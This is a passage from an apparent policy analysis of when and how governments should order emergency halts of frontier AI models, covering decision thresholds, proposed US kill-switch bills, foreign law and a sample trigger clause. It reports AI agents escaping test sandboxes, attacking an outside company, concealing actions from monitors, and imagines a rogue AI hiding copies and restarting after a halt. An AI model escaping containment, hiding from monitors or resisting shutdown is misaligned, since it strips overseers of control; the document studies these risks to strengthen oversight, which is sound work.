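For example, suppose flooding a valley to build a dam is worth $10 million. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or $18 million, and in ten years people will know which. Its average value is $9 million, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. A planner who waits ten years can build if the valley is worthless and preserve it if it isn't. That planner gets $10 million half the time and $18 million the other half, an average of $14 million. Waiting is therefore worth $4 million more than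 building now, minus the cost of the delay.

Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

This supports halting early when the danger is harder to undo than the halt. Officials can switch a model back on, but they may never be able to recall one that has copied itself around the world. In the running example, a halt that officials can lift after a day is worth almost $14 billion more than one fixed at a full week.

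The same reasoning supports waiting when the halt itself does lasting harm, for example by delaying a patient's diagnosis or bankrupting a small company. Robert Pindyck described this conflict for environmental rules in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), where irreparable damage is a reason to act early and unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait. Officials who face both risks have to compare how much lasting harm halting and waiting would each do.

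Waiting to decide helps only if useful evidence will arrive in time. If a company refuses to release its logs and nobody else can test the model, an official who waits a week will face the same choice with no more evidence, and the danger may have grown.

### When to stop gathering evidence

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out during the Second World War how to test military supplies with as few tests as possible. Testers had usually fixed the number of tests in advance. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Wald showed how to decide after each result whether to continue. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the results so far and stops when the product reaches an upper or lower limit. In 1948 he and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer results on average.

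If a regulator accepts halting in about 1% of safe cases and dismissing about 5% of dangerous ones, Wald's limits are roughly 95 and 0.05. The regulator halts if the total reaches the upper limit and dismisses the warning if it falls to the lower one. In the running example, each alarm multiplies the total by 45 and each silent check divides it by 9.8. After one alarm the total is 45, so the regulator keeps checking. A second alarm raises it to 2,025, and the regulator orders a halt. If the checks after the first alarm are all silent instead, the regulator dismisses the warning after the third.

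These limits do not account for the base rate or the harm each kind of mistake would do. A total of 95 means about a 9% chance of danger here, more than twice the 4% threshold. A regulator should therefore base the limits on the harm from mistakes and from waiting, an approach that Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick developed in 1949. The regulator would then gather more evidence only while the next result could change the decision and is useful enough to justify the harm done by waiting for it.

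After one alarm, both conditions hold. After two, the chance of danger is 67%, and a silent third detector would lower it only to 17%, still far above the threshold. The third result couldn't change the decision, so the regulator should order the halt without it. Waiting another day would also cost $67 billion on average if it cut the preventable share by another 10 percentage points.

Wald's method suits a batch of shells, which stays the same during testing, but a dangerous AI system may spread while officials study it. Officials therefore need a deadline as well as limits, and when the deadline arrives they should act on their latest probability estimate.

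### The precautionary principle

Supporters of precaution argue that officials shouldn't need proof of danger before they act. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The halt threshold is consistent with this weak form of the precautionary principle, because a regulator that halts at 4% acts without certainty but has checked that the halt is worth its cost.

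Stronger forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, so a developer would have to show that its model was safe. This is attractive for AI because the developer holds most of the evidence and profits if the model keeps running, while other people would bear much of the loss.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries some risk. He thinks it appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. This is a serious problem for AI halts. When the government took Fable 5 offline, security experts complained that defenders had lost one of their best tools. Under the strong principle, an official would have had to prove both that leaving the model on was safe and that switching it off was safe,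 and could have proved neither.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein supports paying extra to keep options open and giving special weight to catastrophes, as long as officials also count the risks that precautions create.

His criticism defeats any rule that looks only at the risks of AI, but it is less helpful to officials who can't estimate the probabilities at all. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, people care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes. He also excludes unrealistic threats.

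A short halt of one model could meet these conditions if the suspected danger were both realistic and catastrophic, because the halt's worst outcome would usually be tolerable. Cutting off electricity wouldn't, because that could itself be a catastrophe.

### When the possible loss is enormous

If the possible loss is large enough, the formula justifies a halt on almost any evidence. If the regulator fears human extinction and values that loss at $1,000 trillion, the threshold for halting all frontier models falls to 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. In the running example, the chance of danger is about 1 in 9,800 even after a week without an alarm, which is above that threshold. The regulator would therefore have to halt every frontier model every week, at a cost of about $1 trillion a year.

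Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fantastic reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

Part of the answer is to give each danger its own probability. The 1-in-1,000 base rate is for a danger that would cost $1 trillion, so a regulator can't also use it for extinction. If 1 in 10,000 real dangers led to extinction, the average loss would rise to only $1.1 trillion and the threshold would fall only to 3.6%. If 1 in 100 did, the threshold would be below 0.4%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so using separate probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

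Other philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century French naturalist, suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. But small risks add up. An official who ignored a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster every week for 20 years would have accepted a total risk of about 10%.

A cap on the size of the loss would also stop extreme outcomes from dominating the decision. But with a cap of $10 trillion, officials would have to treat a $100 trillion loss as no worse than a $10 trillion one.

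The halt has extreme risks too, such as leaving a country without its best defences during a major cyberattack. An official who counts remote catastrophes from AI must also count those from the halt, though there's no reason to expect the two risks to cancel out exactly. The official should also ask what a week's halt would achieve. If nobody can use the week to make the system safer, the halt may only postpone the disaster.

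The most practical answer is to require evidence that something has changed before issuing an emergency order. If the danger is the same every week, governments should deal with it through permanent rules, such as testing before release.

### Whether people can still regain control

Gruetzemacher distinguishes between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. The share of the loss that a halt would prevent, s, may still be large in the first case but is usually close to zero in the second, where a halt would add its own damage to the disaster. Even then, a temporary containment could be worthwhile if it gave people time to protect themselves.

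A halt is most urgent just before control becomes impossible to regain. Gruetzemacher describes four cases of systems that actively resist control, based on how capable the system is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. The last column of the table applies the threshold to each case.

| Case | What the system is like | What a day's delay might do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Resists shutdown, but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain | Little, so officials can usually gather more evidence |
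| Self-exfiltration window | Very capable and newly independent, but without backup copies or a wide presence | Make control impossible to regain, so officials should halt on weaker evidence |
| Swarm | Many weaker agents that copy themselves across cloud services and personal devices | Make removal steadily harder |
| Entrenched rogue AI | Very capable, deeply embedded and prepared for countermeasures | Use up whatever chance remains, if there is one |

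During a self-exfiltration window, waiting a day could plausibly cut the preventable share below 7%, the level below which halting at once is the better choice. Gruetzemacher also describes "slow capture", in which people lose control over years as they come to depend on AI and forget how to manage without it. In that case, waiting a day does no harm, and an emergency halt is a poor remedy.

Officials may be unable to tell whether they can still regain control of an AI system. If they wrongly assume they can't, they give up a halt that could have worked, whereas a halt ordered after control is gone for good causes disruption without restoring it. They should therefore treat doubtful cases as recoverable when the disruption is tolerable.

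This reasoning doesn't extend to shutting down power and industrial production. For that, Gruetzemacher asks for "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level, and generally opposes automatic triggers because a false alarm would do so much harm. The possible exception is an automatic shutdown with an extreme threshold, for when people can no longer carry out a halt themselves. Gruetzemacher also concedes that officials may be unable to get such strong verification quickly. A government that insisted on it might therefore use this last resort too late.

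### Halting by default

A default rule sets what happens if people can't decide before the deadline. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that the company introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

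The monitoring covers tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In August OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra, a model it was then developing and thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work monitored.

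Pausing by default makes sense for internal research, because a mistaken pause delays a project but doesn't cut the public off from a service. If pausing a run costs $1 million and would prevent half of a possible $1 billion loss, it is worth pausing whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.2%. Responders will rarely be able to establish within half an hour that the chance is lower than that.

The rule might also have led OpenAI to pause the test that its responders let continue on 27 June.

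OpenAI later replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff following the default would have paused the agents more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test.

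In a real incident in September, a model in training got onto the internet. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have taken the missing automatic stop as a sign that the run could safely continue. To prevent this, a default rule should name the person who must act and make clear that the duty applies even when an automatic system does nothing.

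In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of being told to. Most of any remaining delay will therefore come from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI's goal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That would prevent hesitation like that in September, but it would also remove the person who might notice a false alarm.

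If the Control Room service fails, it defaults to denying every request for model output from the research jobs it controls (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Anyone who disabled the service could therefore stop much of OpenAI's research at once. That risk is probably acceptable for research, but the same default would be dangerous for a model that hospitals use.

It's hard to judge whether OpenAI has set its defaults well. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not said how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. If staff find that nearly every pause was unnecessary, they may start dismissing alarms too quickly to avoid another pause.

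A default to halt also doesn't help if no alarm sounds. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its own monitoring system ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were detected every time.

Applying the 30-minute rule to a widely used public model would be much riskier. An attacker could trigger a halt with any alarm that nobody could disprove in half an hour, without having to fabricate convincing evidence. The default should therefore be milder when more people depend on the system. OpenAI's monitoring can stop a single customer's conversation because of a flag, even though OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring* warns that a flag doesn't establish that the AI disobeyed its instructions. Weak evidence is enough in that case because stopping one conversation does little harm.

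For a whole public model, the default could be to briefly restrict one risky ability, such as running code. The restriction would end automatically unless officials found stronger evidence.

### When to lift a halt

Barnett and colleagues want a halt to be reversible "once safety is assured". To decide when that is, officials can repeat the threshold calculation using the remaining danger and the cost of extending the halt by another week. They should ignore what the halt has already cost, because lifting it won't recover that money.

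In the running example, two alarms put the chance of danger at 67%. If another week of the halt would cost $20 billion and still prevent half of the loss, the regulator should lift the halt once the chance of danger falls below 4%. To bring it that low, the regulator would need evidence that is about 49 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. One result without an alarm from a new, independent detector wouldn't be enough, but two would. Testers would have to run an isolated copy of the model to get those results.

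If the danger was real, officials also need to know that somebody has removed it. Before ending its September pause, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap the model used and to do more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses), according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI's red-teaming was worthwhile. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and that they escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings. Those routes would have stayed open if OpenAI had closed only the original gap, as other routes did after its first repairs in July.

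OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, without internet access. It said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. OpenAI also decided for itself that the work was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research later disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

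An AI system that resists control would require a stricter test. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on many personal devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that officials are relaxing the halt, the program restarts the AI. A lack of activity during a halt would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them.

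OpenAI resumed work gradually after the Hugging Face attack. It first restored a limited way for models to run code, then reviewed each research job separately. It said it was prioritizing safety and alignment work. Officials could bring back a public model in a similar way, giving hospitals and security teams access first and restoring the model's riskiest abilities last.

If investigators show that the alarm was false, officials should lift the halt at once. If the danger was real, or nobody can tell, they should lift it when all of these conditions hold:

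1. Investigators can explain what caused the warning signs.
2. Someone independent of the developer has tried to reproduce the danger after the repair and failed.
3. The developer has searched for surviving copies, stolen passwords and other ways back in.
4. The developer can restore the system in stages and stop it again quickly.

Investigators may never find the cause, so the first condition can't be absolute. For a halt of one model, officials should have to justify each extension with evidence, and lift the halt if the remaining danger is below the threshold. When a system is resisting control, the halt should continue until the people who want to lift it can show that the danger has gone, unless continuing the halt would do more harm than the AI could. On the day they order a halt, officials should state which rule applies, so that the developer knows what it has to prove.

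## Writing the legal trigger and the standard of proof

An official who decides a halt is worth ordering still needs a law that permits it. The law must state what the official has to find (the legal trigger) and how strong the evidence must be (the standard of proof). Lawmakers usually choose the standard from a short list of phrases that courts already know, ranked by how much evidence each requires.

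### The ladder of standards

Courts avoid putting numbers on these phrases. For *Burdens of Proof* (1982), C.M.A. McCauliff asked US federal judges for numbers, and the table uses rough averages of their answers, except for "more likely than not", which means anything above 50%. The last column shows how harmful a missed danger would have to be, compared with a needless halt, for each standard to be the right one.

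| Standard | What an official needs | Rough probability | Harm from a miss, compared with a needless halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to the danger, more than a hunch | 30% | 2.3 times as great |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | About what US police need to make an arrest | 45% | 1.2 times as great |
| More likely than not | Stronger evidence for the danger than against it | Just over 50% | Equal |
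| Clear and convincing evidence | Evidence that makes the danger highly probable | 75% | One third as great |

In the running example, a miss does 24 times as much harm as needlessly halting every frontier model for a week, so a halt is justified once the chance of danger reaches 4%. All four standards of proof require a much higher probability. A single alarm puts the chance of danger at 4.3%, which is above the halt threshold but too low even for reasonable suspicion. Two independent alarms put it at 67%, which would satisfy every standard except clear and convincing evidence. Under that standard, the regulator would have to wait another day for a third alarm.

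Lawmakers can solve this by requiring officials to prove that there is a material risk of catastrophe, rather than that a catastrophe is coming. A regulator with a well-tested detector could then be very confident that a 4% risk exists, while still thinking that the model is probably safe. Drafters therefore have to decide how large the risk must be and, separately, how sure officials must be that it is that large. Setting both very low would barely limit officials' power, because they could order a halt on the suspicion that there might be some risk.

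### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill (H.R. 9917), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt, acting through the country's cybersecurity agency, CISA. It covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

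The revenue test could exclude the models that people understand least. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. A court might let the Secretary count revenue from a company's other large models, but on either reading the bill would not cover a new company with a powerful model and few customers. The Secretary could fix some of this in the yearly updates to the definitions that the bill requires.

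The Secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of "covered incident", as long as it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
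4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights.

The fourth kind is much broader than loss of control in the strict sense, because it doesn't require that control be hard to regain. A coding agent that deleted a customer's database against instructions could qualify, even if its operator could stop it with one click. The fourth kind also makes the thresholds for deaths and damage less important, because officials don't need to show that they were met if a system was pursuing an unintended goal. The thresholds would matter mainly when a system did harm through a plain malfunction.

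Under the bill, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred" before ordering a halt. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in a list of things the Secretary must consider when writing rules about companies' ability to shut systems down. Elsewhere, the bill lets the Secretary refer a company to the Attorney General for a violation that is "about to occur", so a court could infer that the drafters deliberately left future incidents out of the emergency power. The Secretary would probably have to wait for an expected incident to happen, but could order a halt over one that ended last month, because nothing in the bill requires the danger to be continuing.

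The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, describes a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. That scale is also only a factor for the Secretary to consider when writing the rules. But an emergency order itself must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which gives a court some basis for striking down an excessive one.

The bill contains no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination, so a court would probably apply the ordinary test for agency decisions, under which officials must give a rational explanation supported by the record. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and report the determination to Congress, but has no deadline for the report.

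A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. Judges can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, but this bill gives them no deadline.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. However, the bill does not count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the bill would let a company whose shutdown mechanism failed leave a dangerous model running for a month without breaking the law. Lawmakers should exclude emergency orders from that grace period.

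### The FRONTIER Act's forward-looking trigger

A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident has occurred. The power would cover models still in development and models that a company uses only internally. It would apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

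The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This is a weak test of urgency, because a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. The bill should have required that the harm, or the loss of the last good chance to prevent it, be near.

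Orders come in two stages. A provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination" and lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has gone.

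At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but US officials already use it when they suspend government contractors. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared it to the probable cause needed for an arrest. If courts read the bill the same way, the standard would be close to "reasonable grounds to believe".

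The weakness is that a developer could lose its model for 45 days before anyone independent examined the evidence. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, would run the hearing, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so under these rules it would have ended before a court could review the evidence.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop officials from avoiding the procedure's requirements by sending an export-control letter for the same reason. They might still send one and cite a different reason, such as use by a foreign military.

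### Three cases

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack and the cyber abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when they introduced the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The bill probably would not have covered either case.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill's exclusion for red-teaming also covers "other structured testing", which it leaves undefined. Even if the government won that argument, the bill's criterion for companies concerns technology that others can use. The bill might therefore have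 allowed an order against GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the attack, but not against the internal research model that carried out most of it.

The FRONTIER Act would fit this case better, since it covers internal use and does not exclude tests from the emergency power. The Secretary would still have had to show a material risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could reasonably have argued this, because hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company and another model had regained access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

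The June 2026 bypass finding fits none of the four covered incidents. Amazon's researchers directed the model, the public evidence showed no harm, and the work was arguably a structured test. If a China-linked group had also used the bypass, as officials reportedly suspected, the test exclusion would no longer apply, but officials would have had to argue that a model obeying an attacker was pursuing its own unintended goal.

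Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome of the June case could have depended on the phrase "not publicly available". Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it meets that description, and Anthropic would have pointed to the weaker public models that found the same flaws. However, a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". The government could argue that Congress meant to stop developers from using one model's abilities to excuse another's. The two provisions support different answers, so lawmakers should settle whether help available from other public models counts as publicly available before a real case depends on it.

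For the third case, suppose a company discovers that its public model has been hiding from its monitors that it can write attack code, and nobody has been hurt. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary act immediately, because concealment is a covered incident in itself, even if the hidden ability isn't dangerous. But the testing exclusion would probably apply if the model hid the ability only during a formal evaluation, which is where developers are most likely to catch this behaviour.

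The FRONTIER Act would require the company to report such deception if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its only exception, for evaluations designed to draw out deception, is much narrower. A halt would need a separate finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This division is better because a hidden ability should always be investigated, even though it only sometimes justifies a shutdown.

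### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had left committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original version would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. This restriction was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The new version would override only weaker state laws, though Trahan had published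 an outline but no bill text. Neither version's list of subjects plainly includes emergency halts, so California's plan for its own shutdown power might survive.

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a third bill that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Members of both parties told the Associated Press that week that no AI bill would move soon. Senator Mark Warner explained that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". Democrats won both chambers in November. Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety laws but considers the outcome uncertain because a Republican still holds the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

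### The EU, the UK, California and China

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Under the EU AI Act, a panel of scientists can alert the Commission when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk across the Union. The standard is higher for safety measures, which the Commission can demand after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Strangely, the clause on withdrawal and recall has no evidential test of its own and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would normally have to give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though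 it can shorten this in an urgent case. The Act also doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model either.

In the UK, the MP Alex Sobel and the peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed amendments on AI emergencies to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government put forward its own clause in October 2026. The bill introduced in November 2025 already contained a related power for ministers to direct operators of essential services, including large data centres, when they considered this necessary for national security and proportionate. Because that test depends on the minister's own view, a court would mostly ask whether the view was rational. An order to a British data centre would also do little about a model that runs in the United States and serves British users.

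California's SB 53 gives the state information but no power to halt a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. An official who received an alarming report could ask the company to stop, publicise the danger or look for another law to use. The reports would still help a federal official who had the power to order a halt, which is one reason to be wary of a federal law that overrides the reporting requirement.

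China has broader powers with less precise triggers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. The Cybersecurity Law lets officials, with approval from the State Council (the country's cabinet), temporarily limit network communications in a particular area to protect national security and public order. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI safety among the risks officials should monitor. These powers would let officials act quickly on weak evidence, but they give a company little basis for challenging a halt, since almost any emergency could count as a threat to "public order".

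### What older US laws offer

US officials already have several emergency powers, which differ mainly in who has to agree before or soon after the government acts.

| Law | What officials must find | First outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to certain military users | Very limited court review |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | For wired networks, a war or threat of war that the president has proclaimed | Courts, with no special deadline |
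| Consumer Product Safety Act | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death or serious injury | A judge, before the government can force a company to act |
| Aviation emergency orders | An emergency that requires immediate action for air safety | An independent board, within five days of a request |

Export controls are fast, but they are a poor general power for halting AI systems. They restrict foreigners' access, so a company that could reliably check its users' nationality could keep serving Americans, even if the model was just as dangerous when Americans used it. They also generally don't cover software that anyone can freely download. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies, so a company contesting a halt would mainly have to argue that officials had violated the constitution or exceeded their authority.

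Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of communications facilities. Franklin Roosevelt used it after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 to give a government board control over radio stations. The power over wired networks requires a war or the threat of one, while the power over radio also covers other national emergencies. An AI data centre may not count as a communications facility, and no president has used the law to shut down the internet. If the statute didn't apply, a president could not rely on the emergency alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised it.

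Aviation is the best model for quick review of an emergency order. The Federal Aviation Administration can make an order against an airline's or pilot's certificate effective immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to review whether there is really an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the order stops taking effect during the appeal. The Kill Switch Act sets the same deadlines, but the company has to ask the official who issued the order, the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the halt continues if the Secretary doesn't respond.

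Courts have accepted emergency orders without a prior hearing when the statute limits them. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a power to close dangerous surface mines immediately. The justices relied on the law's fairly specific criteria and on the mine owners' access to prompt review afterwards.

Judges have read "imminent" broadly. In a 1972 case about pesticides, *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit held that a hazard could be imminent without being an immediate crisis, as long as there was a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that ordinary proceedings would take. Seven years later, in *Dow Chemical v. Blum*, a judge upheld an emergency ban on a weedkiller even though he wrote that he would not have ordered it on the same evidence. A court may therefore not correct a mistaken halt of an AI system, since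 the judge may ask only whether a rational official could have ordered it.

### A low standard or a high one

Supporters of a low standard of proof can point out that strong evidence usually arrives late and that the developer holds most of it. Under a high standard, a company could avoid a halt by withholding its logs. A short halt of one model does limited harm, so in the running example a single alarm is enough to justify it. A prompt review can then lift the halt if the model turns out to be safe.

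About 22 of every 23 such halts would stop a safe model. Review can fail to correct these mistakes, because a developer may be unable to prove within a few days that its model isn't dangerous. Even if the developer wins the review, some customers will leave permanently. A low standard would also make it easier for an attacker to induce a shutdown.

Adam Thierer, a critic of the power, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. If he is right, a halt would usually come too late to prevent much of the loss, which is another reason to set a high standard for ordering one. Reason also blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. That comparison is a stronger argument against permanent licensing than against a short emergency order, which ends without the company needing approval.

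The law should set a low standard of proof for the first halt order and a higher one for extending it. Requiring strong evidence on the first day would be too risky when a danger could soon become impossible to stop. An extension should require more evidence because a longer halt does more damage, and officials who have had a week to investigate should be able to show more than they could in the first hour.

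### A sample trigger clause

> 1. The Secretary may order a developer to restrict or suspend a frontier model for up to seven days if recorded facts give reasonable grounds to believe that:
>    - (a) developing, testing or using the model creates a material risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whether or not any harm has occurred;
>    - (b) waiting for stronger evidence could make that harm much harder to prevent; and
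>    - (c) the order would on average prevent more harm than it causes, and no milder order would do nearly as well.
> 2. Events during a test count as evidence. If the order is against a public model, the Secretary must explain in the order why the danger also exists in public use.
> 3. When issuing the order, the Secretary must give the developer the facts, the reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer must preserve the model's weights and logs.
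> 4. A panel independent of the Secretary and the developer must review the order within five days, or within 24 hours if it affects more than one developer. The panel may suspend or narrow the order.
> 5. The panel may extend the order by up to 14 days at a time if the Secretary proves that paragraph 1(a) is more likely than not true, and that continuing the halt would still prevent more harm than it causes.
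> 6. If the Secretary proves that the model is resisting human control, the order continues until the developer proves that the danger has gone, or until the panel finds that the halt is doing more harm than the model could.

Paragraph 1 sets a moderate standard of proof. Officials need good reason to believe that the risk exists, but the probability of disaster can be well below 50%. The words "whether or not any harm has occurred" let them act before an incident. Part (b) limits the power to emergencies, since a danger that will be just as preventable next month can go through an ordinary proceeding. The dollar and death figures come from the FRONTIER Act, but the clause drops the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, because many small attacks by copies of one model can add up to the same harm.

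Part (c) puts the halt threshold into law without fixing a percentage. The threshold depends on how much harm the halt would do, so a single number would be wrong for most cases. Suppose officials in the running example suspended every frontier model after one alarm. If a second, independent detector then raised no alarm, the chance of danger would fall to about 0.5%, and officials would have to lift the order.

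The second paragraph would let officials use as evidence a test that escaped containment, as happened at OpenAI, or a model that hid its abilities from evaluators. It would also protect a public model from a halt if its alarming behaviour appeared only with its safeguards switched off. The third paragraph would prevent a repeat of the June letter, which gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, and would stop the developer from destroying evidence while making repairs.

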